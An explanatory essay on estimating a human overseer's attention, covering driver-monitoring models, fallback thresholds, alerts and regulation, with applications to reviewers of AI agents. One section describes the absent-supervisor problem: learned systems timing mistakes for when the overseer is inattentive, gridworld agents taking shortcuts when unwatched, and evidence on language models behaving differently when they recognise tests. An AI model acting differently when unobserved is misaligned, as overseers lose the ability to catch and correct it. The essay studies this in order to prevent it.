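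Missing readings can share a fault, just as ordinary ones can. A sticker over the lens produces thousands of missing frames, and a filter that counted each one as separate evidence would soon put the probability of inattention close to 1. The multiplier of 0.2 should therefore apply mainly when the blockage begins. After that, a sensible design would keep the estimated probability of attention from rising until the camera has a view of the driver again. This departs from the fitted model, but the error it risks is a false alarm.

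Gaps are much longer when the overseer reviews an AI agent's requests and the evidence comes from planted test items. Suppose the reviewer's chances of lapsing and recovering between requests are also 5 and 10 per cent, and the developer plants one test item in every 50 requests. When the next item arrives, the weight of the last result has shrunk to 0.85^50, or about 0.0003. Test items at that rate can show how well the reviewer performs on average, but they give almost no information about whether the reviewer is attentive now. The filter would have to rely on weaker signals that come with every request, such as review time. It should also account for elapsed time, because a reviewer can lapse or recover over a lunch break.

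### Adding actions and rewards

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends a hidden Markov model with actions the system can take, such as staying silent, sounding an alert or slowing down, and with rewards, which are numbers that measure how good or bad each outcome is. A designer might set the reward at −1 for a needless alert and −1,000 for a fault that nobody corrects. A discount factor slightly below 1 makes rewards in the distant future count for less than immediate ones. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible belief, and solving the POMDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

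The belief update stays the same except that the probabilities of lapsing and recovering may now depend on the action, so an alert can raise the belief before any new reading arrives. Suppose the designer assumes that a buzzer raises the chance of recovery from 10 to 50 per cent. At a belief of 0.04, sounding the buzzer lifts the predicted belief to 0.52, compared with 0.14 without it. If the buzzer does not wake this driver, the rise is false reassurance that comes entirely from the designer's assumption. Developers therefore need to measure how alerts and questions affect real people.

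### An experiment with questions to the driver

Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues, in *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, made such a measurement at the University of California, Berkeley. They considered a car that keeps driving itself but sometimes asks the person inside to identify an object it can't recognise. The car could also ask about objects it has already identified, to check whether the person is attentive or to draw their attention back to the road.

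Because of the pandemic, the experiment ran as a ten-minute web game. Fifty-six people took part, and about 40 gave usable data. Each player watched from above as a car drove along a straight road, where a new object appeared every 10 seconds. When the car prompted the player about an object, the player had 4 seconds to press the right key. In alternate 150-second periods, players also had to solve arithmetic problems such as 67 − 59, with 5 seconds for each.

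The objects came in groups of three, and the car always needed help with the last one. In a third of the groups, chosen at random, it also asked about the second object, 10 seconds earlier. In another third it also asked about the first, 20 seconds earlier, and in the rest it asked only about the last. The researchers call the extra questions attention queries. They looked exactly like the necessary ones, so players couldn't tell which answers mattered.

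The sums distracted players, raising their average response time by 364 milliseconds, from 1,807 to 2,171, and lowering the share of correct answers from 96.6 to 89.4 per cent. When players were distracted, an attention query 10 seconds before the necessary question cut their response time to that question from 2,172 to 2,018 milliseconds. At 70 km/h, a vehicle travels 3 metres in the 154 milliseconds saved. A query 20 seconds before the question had no detectable effect on response time, and queries at either interval did not improve the share of correct answers.

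Versions of the paper differ on how large the saving is relative to the differences between people. In a shorter version, Pant and colleagues call the effect large, with a standardised difference of 0.67. The technical report gives 0.27, a small effect, which fits the means and spreads it lists. The 0.67 may be a copying error, since it also appears in the report for a different comparison.

It is also unclear whether queries help people who are already attentive. Across distracted and undistracted periods together, players took 1,937 milliseconds after a query and 1,926 without one. If both kinds of period count equally, undistracted players must have been about 175 milliseconds slower after a query. This difference may be noise, since the researchers found no significant effect in undistracted periods, but it is a reason to estimate attention before sending a query.

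### Fitting the two-level model

Pant and colleagues then built a POMDP with two attention levels. Each state combines the hidden attention level with a visible clock that records which kind of question is on the screen and for how long. In the version they used for planning, the clock divides the 4 seconds into three steps of 1.33 seconds. At each step, the system observes a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and updates its belief about the attention level. An answer also resets the clock, so the transition probabilities depend on the response as well as the action.

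Nobody had labelled the players' attention from moment to moment, so the researchers estimated the probabilities with the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts with a guess at all the probabilities and uses them to calculate how likely the player was to be attentive at each step, given the whole record of questions and answers. It then re-estimates the probabilities by counting each step as partly attentive and partly inattentive. For example, if a step is 80 per cent likely to be attentive and the player answered correctly, it adds 0.8 to the count of correct answers for the attentive level and 0.2 to the count for the inattentive level. The algorithm repeats these two stages until the estimates stop changing. Each round's estimates make the data at least as probable as the previous ones did, but the result can depend on the first guess. Pant and colleagues started from a model in which inattentive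 people answer later and less accurately and a question tends to raise attention.

The algorithm finds patterns in the answers but does not name them. *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration* (2018) tracked a driver's hands in a simulator, used a program to find the hidden states, and then had a person label each one, for example as turning left. Pant and colleagues can call their higher level "attentive" because people in it answer faster and are correct more often, so the name resembles an outcome label. The level could also reflect how tired players were or how quickly they pressed keys.

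The researchers checked the fitted model against ten models with random parameters by comparing the probability each assigned to a sequence of 250 steps. The fitted model assigned it 4.6 times the probability that the best random model did. That is an advantage of only about 0.6 per cent per step, and random models are easy to beat. A comparison with a model that has no hidden attention level would be more useful, because it would show whether tracking attention improves predictions of people's answers.

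### A gain on simulated people

The researchers used the fitted model both to choose a policy for asking attention queries and to play the part of the driver in testing it. They simulated each policy 100 times for 100 steps:

| Policy | Necessary questions answered correctly | Average response time (steps) | Attention queries per necessary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention queries | 92.8% | 1.57 | 0 |
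| Ask at random | 95.4% | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Ask when inattention is more likely by a set margin | 95.9% | 1.54 | 2.90 |
| Learned policy | 98.2% | 1.56 | 0.83 |

The learned policy gave 5.4 percentage points more correct answers than asking nothing, and needed fewer than a third as many queries as the rule based on the belief alone. With 100 runs, differences this large are not due to chance. But no person ever used the policy, so the 98.2 per cent figure describes what would happen if people behaved exactly like the fitted model.

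The simulated gains may not carry over to people. In the experiment with people, queries made answers faster but had no detectable effect on correctness. In the simulation, the learned policy improved correctness and saved a hundredth of a step, or about 13 milliseconds. The model has one hidden level that governs both speed and accuracy, so a query that moves the simulated player to the higher level must improve accuracy too. Pant and colleagues suggest that correctness didn't improve in the experiment because they could ask only once every 10 seconds, whereas the simulated system could ask at any step. That may be right, but it still has to be tested with people, and they describe such a test as ongoing work.

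The researchers acknowledge that their simulated player also lacks alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts that come too often, so asking as often as possible would produce the fastest answers. To limit the number of queries, they gave each one a small penalty, equal to a hundredth of the reward for a prompt correct answer to a necessary question. A correct reply to the query offset the penalty.

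### Solving the model, and the cost of a shortcut

A planner that can't observe the current state can choose its actions by treating its belief about that state as the state, since the belief is always known. *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control* (2016) sets out this conversion with the driver, unusually, as the decision-maker. The driver has an uncertain view of the road and weighs good driving against the appeal of another task.

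With two hidden levels the belief is a single number, and the calculation is short. The designer lays out a grid of beliefs, say 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and gives each a provisional value of zero. For each belief and each action, a program adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of the beliefs that could follow:

value of *b* = the highest, over all actions, of [expected reward now + discount × average value of the next belief]

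The average covers the possible readings, each weighted by its probability. The program repeats this calculation for the whole grid until the values converge. The policy is the action with the highest total at each belief.

The grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of hidden states grows. With 32 states, the belief is 31 independent numbers, and even ten values for each would give 10^31 grid points. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, note that such problems belong to a class that probably has no efficient exact solution method. Planners for large problems therefore use approximations.

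A common one, called QMDP, works out how good each action would be in each state if the state were visible, and then averages those scores using the current belief. For the two-level driver:

score of an action = *b* × (its score if the driver is attentive) + (1 − *b*) × (its score if the driver is inattentive)

This is fast, but it assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. Suppose the planner can ask a question that carries a small penalty and does nothing except reveal the driver's state. If the state were already known, asking would be worse than staying silent, whether or not the driver was attentive. Asking is therefore also worse in any weighted average of the two cases, so the planner never asks.

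Pant and colleagues appear to have used this shortcut. They calculated a policy as though the attention level were visible, then chose actions according to the belief. Their planner still asked questions because, in their model, a question raises attention, which is useful even when the attention level is visible. But the planner would have given no weight to what the answers revealed, even though learning about the driver's state was one of the two reasons for asking.

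Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured what such shortcuts cost, though for the hidden traits of other drivers and not for an overseer's attention. Their simulated car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within a kilometre, among up to ten other vehicles. It could see where the others were but not how aggressive or polite their drivers were. They compared five planners:

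- One assumed that every driver was normal. It usually reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations, such as hard braking.
- One treated differences between drivers as random noise that it could never learn about. It was safe but never reached the lane more than 80 per cent of the time.
- One estimated each driver's traits and planned as if the average estimate were certain. It generally beat the first two but was still overconfident.
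- QMDP considered the whole range of possible traits, and did better again.
- POMCPOW searched through possible futures while keeping track of what the car would and wouldn't know in each. It matched or beat QMDP.

Compared with the first two planners, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. It clearly outperformed QMDP when the other drivers' traits were independent of one another. When one trait, aggressiveness, determined all the rest, QMDP did about as well, because the car could infer everything it needed from a driver's speed.

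A planner can easily repeat the third planner's mistake with an overseer. If it believed there was a 0.5 probability that a driver was attentive, it would plan for one who is always half attentive and catches a middling share of faults. The real driver is either watching or not, and the best precaution in each case may be quite different from the best one for the average of the two.

These results may understate how much performance QMDP would lose in supervision. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that their car didn't need to take otherwise undesirable actions to learn about other drivers, because it learned by observing them as it drove. A car estimating its own driver's attention may learn little from observation and may have to interrupt the driver, which is the kind of action QMDP undervalues. The other drivers' hidden traits also stayed fixed throughout each run, whereas attention can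 lapse again a minute after the system checks it.

They also tested what happens when the planner is wrong about how much drivers vary. Performance suffered when real drivers varied more than the planner assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less, so the researchers recommend starting from a wide range of possible drivers. A wide starting range also seems sensible for an overseer's lapse and recovery probabilities, which a developer will usually have estimated from a few dozen volunteers.

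The model of Pant and colleagues is small enough that they didn't need a shortcut. It has 14 states, but the clock is visible, so only the attention level is unknown. An ordinary computer can solve the model almost exactly on a grid of 707 points, with 101 beliefs for each of the seven clock positions. The resulting policy would take account of what each answer reveals.

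## Setting how far to rely on the overseer

A system that estimates the probability that its overseer is paying attention still needs a rule for when that probability is too low to continue as before. Under the simplest rule, the system compares the expected loss from continuing for one more step with the loss from using a fallback, and picks the option with the smaller loss.

### Deriving the threshold

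Suppose an attentive driver catches a fault with probability 0.9. An inattentive driver, who may still look up in time or feel the car swerve, catches it with probability 0.2. If the belief that the driver is attentive is *b*, then:

catch probability = 0.9*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) = 0.2 + 0.7*b*

Let one unit be the average harm per step that the car's faults would do if nobody corrected them, allowing for how rarely faults occur. Continuing then does an average of 1 − (0.2 + 0.7*b*), or 0.8 − 0.7*b*, units of harm per step. Suppose the fallback does 0.4 units of harm per step, including lost time and any danger it creates. The two are equal when *b* is about 0.57, so the car should fall back whenever *b* is lower than that.

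In the earlier example of five readings, the car starts at a belief of 0.67 and continues. It falls back after the first "off" (0.20), stays in fallback through the second "off" and the first "on" (0.42), and resumes after the second "on" (0.79). After a long run of "on" readings, a single "off" leaves the belief above the threshold, so the car continues until a second "off".

The general formula, with *L* for the stakes (the harm per step if nobody corrected the faults) and *F* for the cost of the fallback per step, is:

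threshold = (1 − catch probability when inattentive − *F*/*L*) / (catch probability when attentive − catch probability when inattentive)

| Fallback cost as a share of the stakes (*F*/*L*) | Fall back when the belief is below |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 or less | Always |

If the car enters roadworks where faults do twice as much harm, *F*/*L* halves from 0.4 to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 0.86. At 0.1 or less, the car shouldn't rely on the driver even if it is certain they are attentive, because an attentive driver still misses one fault in ten. Ratios this low will be common when people review an AI agent's work. A second review takes about ten minutes whether the agent is about to rename a file or delete a backup, but a mistaken deletion does far more harm. For the deletion, even certainty that the first reviewer is attentive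 may not be enough to rely on them alone.

Designers will find *F*/*L* hard to estimate, because it compares minutes of delay with injuries, and a twofold error in it matters more than most improvements to the camera. If the true value is 0.4, an estimate of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.86, and an estimate of 0.8 means the car never falls back.

### What uncertainty adds

For a single choice with these losses, it would be a mistake to be extra cautious just because the estimate of attention is shaky. A reliable estimator might give one car a belief of 0.6, while a doubtful one gives another car a reading that could mean either 0.3 or 0.9, with equal probability. The second car's expected loss from continuing is either 0.59 or 0.17, which averages to 0.38, the same as the first car's. Expected loss is linear in *b*, so only the average belief matters, and both cars should continue.

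The spread does matter if the system can wait and learn. At a belief of 0.5, continuing has an expected loss of 0.45 for the next step, slightly more than the fallback. But suppose the fallback is a stop that the car can't quickly undo, and another camera reading is due in 10 seconds. That reading has a 57 per cent chance of being "on", which would raise the belief to 0.83 and cut the expected loss from continuing in the following step to 0.22. Over the two steps, the expected loss is 0.75 for waiting and 0.80 for stopping at once. If the fallback is easy to undo, the car can lower this to 0.70 by falling back first and resuming after an "on".

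New evidence has this value only if it could change the decision. Before falling back, the system can gather evidence by waiting or by asking the driver a question, though a question also interrupts the driver.

A better camera doesn't help when the catch probabilities are poorly known. If "attentive" means only that the driver's eyes are on the road, the interval from the Volvo test track suggests that attentive drivers might catch anywhere from 61 to 81 per cent of faults. The threshold could then be anywhere from 0.98 (at 61 per cent) to 0.66 (at 81 per cent), so a belief of 0.8 that the driver is attentive could be well above it or well below it. For a single decision, the designer can use the middle value of 72 per cent, which gives a threshold of 0.77. If the threshold will be used for millions of decisions, it is worth staging more faults to narrow the range.

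Repetition also matters when the same error affects every decision. Suppose a camera reading that gives a belief of 0.7 that the driver is attentive comes equally often from drivers with bare eyes and drivers in sunglasses. At this reading, the bare-eyed drivers are always attentive, but those in sunglasses are attentive only 40 per cent of the time. If the system can't tell the two groups apart, continuing is the right choice, with an average loss of 0.31 per step. Over 1,000 steps, however, continuing leads to a loss of 100 units with a bare-eyed driver and 520 with one in sunglasses, compared with 400 for the fallback. The errors don't cancel out, and the drivers in sunglasses bear all the extra risk. If the system could distinguish the two groups, it would continue with bare-eyed drivers and fall back with those in sunglasses, and the average loss would drop from 310 to 250.

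Finally, the formula assumes that faults are equally likely whether or not the driver is attentive. As in the earlier journey whose faults all came in the second half, this may be false. A long, dull stretch of motorway can lull the driver just before the roadworks that confuse the car, and low sun can hide the lane markings from the car while it dazzles the driver. For someone who is inattentive a third of the time, the catch probability depends on where the faults fall:

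- If a third of faults fall in inattentive moments, it is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.67.
- If half of them do, it is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.55.

The loss from continuing rises from 0.33 to 0.45, which exceeds the loss from the fallback, even though the belief and the total number of faults are the same. If faults are twice as frequent in inattentive moments and the total harm is unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.73. To find out whether faults are more frequent in those moments, a developer has to record when they happen as well as how many there are.

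### When the readings stop

In the earlier example of a camera blocked after two "off" readings, the belief rises from 0.04 to 0.58 within two minutes. This is just above the threshold, so the car would resume relying on a driver whose last reading was "off".

The filter also fails when the belief starts high. If the camera is blocked when the belief is 0.985, the belief drifts down towards 0.67, which is still above the threshold, so the car never falls back. A driver could watch the road for a few minutes, then put tape over the lens and read for the rest of the journey.

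Missing data therefore needs its own rule. The earlier suggestion, to keep the belief from rising during a gap, would not stop this driver, so the system should also keep allowing for possible lapses. With a lapse probability of 5 per cent, the belief then loses 5 per cent of its value at each step. Starting from 0.985, it falls below the threshold after 11 steps, or just under two minutes. Starting from 0.04, it stays low. Once the camera can see the driver again, the usual updating resumes, and two "on" readings are enough to restore reliance.

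The rule is unfair to drivers who recover during a gap, but drivers can cause gaps themselves and, without the rule, may learn that gaps are harmless. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe takes a similar approach in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets rules for level 2 cars. The regulation covers what the car must do if the driver cannot confirm that they are involved, and what it must do if the system fails.

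The burden falls on people the camera can't read, such as a driver whose sunglasses block infrared. The car should let them show they are paying attention in another way, for example by steering. Similarly, if a reviewer of an AI agent's work misses two planted test items, the agent should not regain its permissions just because an hour passes without problems. The reviewer should first have to catch some new test items.

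### Responses between carrying on and stopping

A car can also slow down. Suppose this costs 0.15 per step in lost time and halves the expected harm from uncaught faults. Its total cost is 0.15 + 0.5(0.8 − 0.7*b*), or 0.55 − 0.35*b*. The cheapest choice is then to:

- continue at full speed when the belief is above 0.71
- slow down when it is between 0.43 and 0.71
- use the full fallback, such as stopping, when it is below 0.43.

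Slowing helps most near the old threshold of 0.57, where its expected loss is 0.35, compared with 0.40 for either continuing or stopping. If the estimated probability that the driver is paying attention fluctuates around a boundary, the car could keep changing speed, which would annoy the driver and confuse drivers behind. The designer can prevent this by requiring a somewhat higher probability for speeding up than for slowing down.

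Regulation 171 also requires a graded response. A level 2 car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If they are not, it must warn the driver, then stop completely if the driver doesn't respond. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and can't directly assess whether the driver's mind is elsewhere, so a driver who daydreams with their eyes forward and hands on the wheel may never get a warning.

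### Safe-SCAD

Safe-SCAD (Safety of Shared Control in Autonomous Driving), a project by Calinescu and colleagues, is a method for automatically designing a graded response. Its first version is for cars at automation levels 3 and 4. In their example with three attention levels, the controller can turn each of two alerts on or off and choose between two speeds, which gives it eight possible settings.

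If the driver is attentive, the controller turns off the alerts and returns the car to its normal speed. Otherwise, its choice depends on the driver's attention level and the setting already in use. That makes 16 situations with eight choices in each, or 8^16 possible controllers, the figure of about 10^14 given earlier. The controller runs whenever the driver's attention level changes. While the driver is less than attentive, it also runs on a timer, so it can try something stronger if the first alert doesn't work.

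Calinescu and colleagues model the driver and the controller together as a continuous-time Markov chain. As in the hidden Markov model, what happens next depends only on the present state, but a change can happen at any moment, not just at fixed steps. Each possible change has a rate. If only one change is possible, at a rate of *r* per second, it happens within *t* seconds with probability 1 − *e*^(−*rt*). The designer has to supply the rates for the driver, such as how quickly a semi-attentive driver recovers at the lower speed with a buzzer on.

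The method then calculates the total nuisance, progress and risk for a journey. Nuisance depends on which alerts are on, progress on the speed, and risk on both the speed and the driver's level. For any one controller, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the expected totals from the chain, without simulating journeys. A genetic algorithm searches for good controllers by repeatedly combining and altering the best ones found. It produces a set of approximately Pareto-optimal controllers. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other controller improves on one of its totals without doing worse on another. For a four-hour drive, the search took 99 seconds on a desktop computer.

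One advantage over the simple threshold is that nobody has to express delay, annoyance and danger in the same unit beforehand. The manufacturer still has to pick one controller from the set, and that choice implies how much extra risk it accepts for a faster journey.

The results depend on the driver's rates, and Calinescu and colleagues found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They suggest collecting it through surveys, experiments and recorders in customers' cars, which could also make it possible to build a controller for each driver. They describe the project as work in progress, and they had not yet tested the complete loop with people.

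The controller also treats the driver's attention level as known, so in effect its belief is always 0 or 1. Suppose that, with an inattentive driver, the risk per step is 0.8 at full speed and 0.4 at the lower speed, and that the controller slows down whenever the classifier labels the driver inattentive. The model checker will report a risk of 0.4. If the classifier labels an inattentive driver as attentive a fifth of the time, the real risk is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, 20 per cent higher than the verified figure. Mislabelling the driver also switches off the alerts and the timer, so the controller does nothing more until the classification changes.

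The plan to lower the driver's level wherever mathematical checks have not shown DeepTake to be robust should reduce this problem, but a robust prediction can still be wrong. "Robust" means only that a small change in the sensor readings can't change the network's prediction. If a daydreaming driver looks attentive, the network may make the same wrong prediction for every small variation in the readings.

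A later method, DeepDECS, can verify a controller together with the neural network that supplies its perceptions. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) points out that DeepDECS assumes the network's training data represent the conditions it will operate in, and proposes updating the network and the controller during use. This assumption is doubtful for driver monitoring because trials differ so much from ordinary journeys.

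### Planning with the driver's attention hidden

In the master's thesis *Shared control lane-keeping assistance with a potentially distracted human in the loop*, Jansen (2021) built a system that plans without knowing the driver's state. The driver and an assistant both steer a simulated car along a motorway at 80 km/h, and the car adds their inputs together.

The driver is also a program. It switches between attentive and distracted every one to five seconds, steering ideally when attentive and repeating its last steering action when distracted. In a harder version, it oversteers by 10 to 25 per cent when its attention returns. The hardest version adds random errors to every action. Ten times a second, the assistant receives the car's position in the lane, the car's heading and the driver's last steering action. It has to infer attention from those, without a camera pointed at the driver.

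The assistant plans with POMCP, the method that POMCPOW extends. It represents its belief as many guesses about the car and the driver. It simulates what might happen starting from randomly chosen guesses, then keeps those that match what it observes next. The assistant's reward is highest when the car is in the middle of the lane and pointing along the road.

Without help, the simulated driver left the lane before the 100 seconds were up in all 150 runs, 50 with each version. With 1,500 simulated futures per decision, the best assistant completed all 150. But it took 2.5 to 3.5 seconds to choose each tenth of a second of steering, which is at least 25 times too slow for a real car. With 10,000 simulated futures, each choice took about 22 seconds. The simulation paused while the assistant planned.

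Most failures happened because the assistant's guesses converged on a wrong state. For example, if all the guesses are that the driver is attentive, none may match what a distracted driver does next, and the assistant then steers at random. To prevent this, Jansen regularly added guesses with a randomly chosen attention state, which helped but did not eliminate the problem. The two-state filter avoids it because its belief never quite reaches 0 or 1.

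The success rate probably overstates how well the assistant would work with people, because the assistant planned with the same driver model that generated the driver's behaviour. Jansen thinks commercial lane-keeping systems that ignore the driver's attention would very likely do better. The thesis is therefore evidence that a system can infer attention from steering and act on it under ideal conditions, but not that doing so improves on simpler methods.

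### More freedom when nobody is watching

A system that estimates low attention can take more control. In ten of Jansen's runs with the simplest driver, the assistant had a wrong belief and steered so hard that it overrode the driver and took the car off the road. The driver was attentive in three of those runs.

A system that learns from its overseer's corrections could develop the worse habit of making mistakes when the overseer isn't paying attention. Suppose a developer trains a car by deducting one point for each correction. With the catch probabilities used above, the car loses an average of 0.9 points for a bad lane change when the driver is attentive and 0.2 when the driver is not. If the car has access to the attention estimate, training will tend to shift bad lane changes to times when the driver is inattentive, even if the car has no intention to deceive.

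Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, called this the absent supervisor problem and built a small test for it. A program moves around a grid towards a goal, losing a point for each step. It can take a long route or a short cut, and it loses an extra 30 points for the short cut only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present half the time, and the program can tell when. Two standard learning programs both took the short cut when the supervisor was absent.

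That happened because the scoring gave the programs no reason to do anything else. Leike and colleagues suggested penalising any dependence of the program's behaviour on the supervisor's presence, or inspecting at random so that the program always has reason to behave as if watched. If the shortcut saved 4 steps, unpredictable inspections would deter it as long as they happened more than 4 times in 30. An attention estimator undermines random inspection if its output reaches the program, because the inspections are then predictable.

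It is unclear how much today's language models change their behaviour when they think nobody is watching. Most of the evidence concerns a related question, whether they behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes this evidence as mixed. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention being tested tend to behave more safely, while Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such awareness had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. A developer could more directly test the effect of being watched by telling some AI agents that people are monitoring the session and others that nobody is,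 as in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026).

Designers can take a sensible precaution without settling this question. As estimated attention falls, the set of actions the system may take can shrink or stay the same, but it must not grow. This means a car must not overtake more boldly because the driver is unlikely to object. It also means an AI agent must not treat silence as approval, because an agent that goes ahead if the reviewer hasn't answered within ten minutes has the most freedom when the reviewer is asleep.

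The rule works best if the attention estimate goes to a separate program that removes options, not to the software that plans or learns. The planner may still infer that the driver is inattentive from being limited to a lower speed, but by then the riskier options are gone. The developer should also penalise bad actions in training whether or not the overseer noticed them.

A high estimate of the overseer's attention should allow a system to do everything its safety case covers, but no more. Regulators face a similar question with driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), an entry in a register of vehicle rules, a proposed amendment to Regulation 171 covers both better monitoring of driver disengagement and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself away from motorways. GlobalAutoRegs also records Norway's reservations about draft changes to the regulation. Norway welcomed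 the improved monitoring but objected that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring driver assistance too close to full automation.

The failure-rate formula supports Norway's concern. Suppose better monitoring raises the share of time that drivers are attentive from 80 to 95 per cent, while the new manoeuvres raise the stakes from 1 to 1.5. The expected harm from uncaught faults falls slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20 per step. But if hands-off driving also lowers an attentive driver's catch probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the expected harm rises to 0.35. In that case, better monitoring has made the road more dangerous because it was used to justify these changes.

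### Emergencies in which stopping is dangerous

Restricting a system can cause harm. Suppose a car is in a tunnel with no hard shoulder, where stopping carries a penalty of 0.9 per step. The penalty for continuing is at most 0.8, even if the driver is certainly inattentive, so the car should drive on to the exit. This is consistent with the rule because driving on was already permitted, but the car still may not overtake on the way.

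Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop if the driver doesn't take over when asked. UNECE allows automated lane keeping above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during this manoeuvre, so when a driver doesn't respond, the car may cross lanes of traffic with nobody supervising.

The car also gets more latitude than in an ordinary lane change. It may make an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3.7 metres per second squared instead of 3.0, and when it moves towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, it may leave a gap of half a second instead of one second. Taken literally, a rule that inattention may only restrict the car is too strict, because it would forbid this extra latitude even though stopping in the fast lane of a motorway could be far more dangerous.

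The rule should instead apply to actions that advance the task, such as continuing the journey faster. Protective actions can remain available, or even have wider limits, if the designer sets the conditions in advance. UNECE's conditions are a reasonable model. The car may change lanes during the manoeuvre only if this minimises the risk. It must not cause a collision, and it must normally wait three seconds before starting.

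Jansen's results give some support for keeping strong protective actions available while making them hard to trigger. With the simplest driver and at least 2,500 simulated futures, an assistant with its full range of steering left the road in 12 of 200 runs. One limited to gentle steering left the road in 6, because it was too weak to counter a distracted driver who was steering the wrong way in a bend. An assistant that could steer hard but favoured gentle actions left the road only once. This last assistant also planned further ahead, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

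The safety of an exception for emergencies depends on how reliably the system recognises them. If the same software decides whether to continue and estimates the danger of stopping, an error in that estimate can lead it to allow almost any action. The designer should therefore list beforehand which situations count as emergencies and which responses are permitted. Suppose an AI agent is halfway through moving a database when its reviewer stops responding. Stopping immediately could leave the data unusable, so the agent may finish the step that the reviewer approved or restore the old version, but it may not start the next step.

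## Questions, alerts and the cost of interrupting

Besides monitoring the overseer by camera, a system can send them three kinds of message. A *probe* is a question or planted test item used to check whether the overseer is paying attention. An *alert* is meant to restore their attention. A *request for help* asks for something the system needs, such as the name of an object it can't recognise.

One message may serve all three purposes. When a car asks the driver whether the shape ahead is a person or a sign, it may need the answer, but a prompt reply is also evidence that the driver is paying attention, and the question may draw the driver's eyes back to the road. The attention queries that Pant and colleagues tested worked this way, because players couldn't tell them from the necessary questions.

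Designers still need to distinguish the three purposes, because a reply shows only that the driver responds when prompted. That is most of what a level 3 driver has to do, but a level 2 driver who looks up only when prompted could answer every question correctly and still let the car drift into a barrier.

Messages also change the behaviour the system is trying to measure. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) makes this point about cars that explain manoeuvres and ask drivers what they want. Whether earlier findings on attention apply to such a car depends on how the observations were obtained. Reply times measured with one question an hour may not hold in a car that gives the driver a message every few minutes.

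### What a question is worth

Suppose the estimated probability that the driver is attentive is 0.6 in the car with the fallback threshold of 0.57. Continuing has an expected loss of 0.38 for the next step and the fallback has a loss of 0.40, so the car should continue. Now suppose the car can first ask a question that 95 per cent of attentive drivers and 25 per cent of inattentive drivers answer in time.

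- The driver answers with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.67. The belief rises to 0.57/0.67, or 0.85, and the car continues with an expected loss of 0.20.
- The driver fails to answer with probability 0.33. The belief drops to 0.03/0.33, or 0.09, and the car falls back at a cost of 0.40.

The expected loss is now 0.67 × 0.20 + 0.33 × 0.40, or about 0.27. Asking the question reduces the expected loss by 0.11, so it is worth asking if the interruption does less harm than that. The harm includes the driver's annoyance, any attention the question takes from the road, and the risk that the driver will take the next question less seriously.

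The same question is worth much less when the belief is near 0 or 1:

| Belief before asking | Expected loss without the question | Expected loss with it | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

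If the belief starts at 0.10, a prompt answer raises it only to 0.30, so the car falls back whatever the driver does. If it starts at 0.98, silence lowers it only to 0.77, so the car continues either way. With these numbers, the question can change the decision only when the belief starts between about 0.26 and 0.95.

A question is also less useful if the car is about to get the same information without asking. One reading from the classifier with error rates of 10 and 20 per cent would also cut the expected loss at 0.6 to 0.27. If that reading arrives at the same time as the answer, and their errors are independent, the question lowers the loss only from 0.270 to 0.254. Questions are therefore most useful when the camera can't show whether the driver is paying attention, because something blocks it or because the driver may be daydreaming with their eyes on the road.

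An alert has value even if the driver doesn't reply. If a buzzer brings back half of inattentive drivers, it raises the belief that the driver is attentive from 0.6 to 0.8 and cuts the expected loss from 0.38 to 0.24. It also helps at lower beliefs than the question does. At 0.3, the buzzer saves about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the question. But this saving depends entirely on how many drivers the buzzer actually brings back, while an answer to the question is evidence about the particular driver.

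### Provoking a reaction

A car can also test whether a person is paying attention by doing something an attentive person would react to. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that tests other drivers this way. It nudges towards their lane, brakes slightly in front of them, or inches into a junction, and then checks whether they slow down or move away.

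The car chooses its actions by expected information gain, which is how much they should reduce its uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −*b* log₂ *b* − (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *b*)

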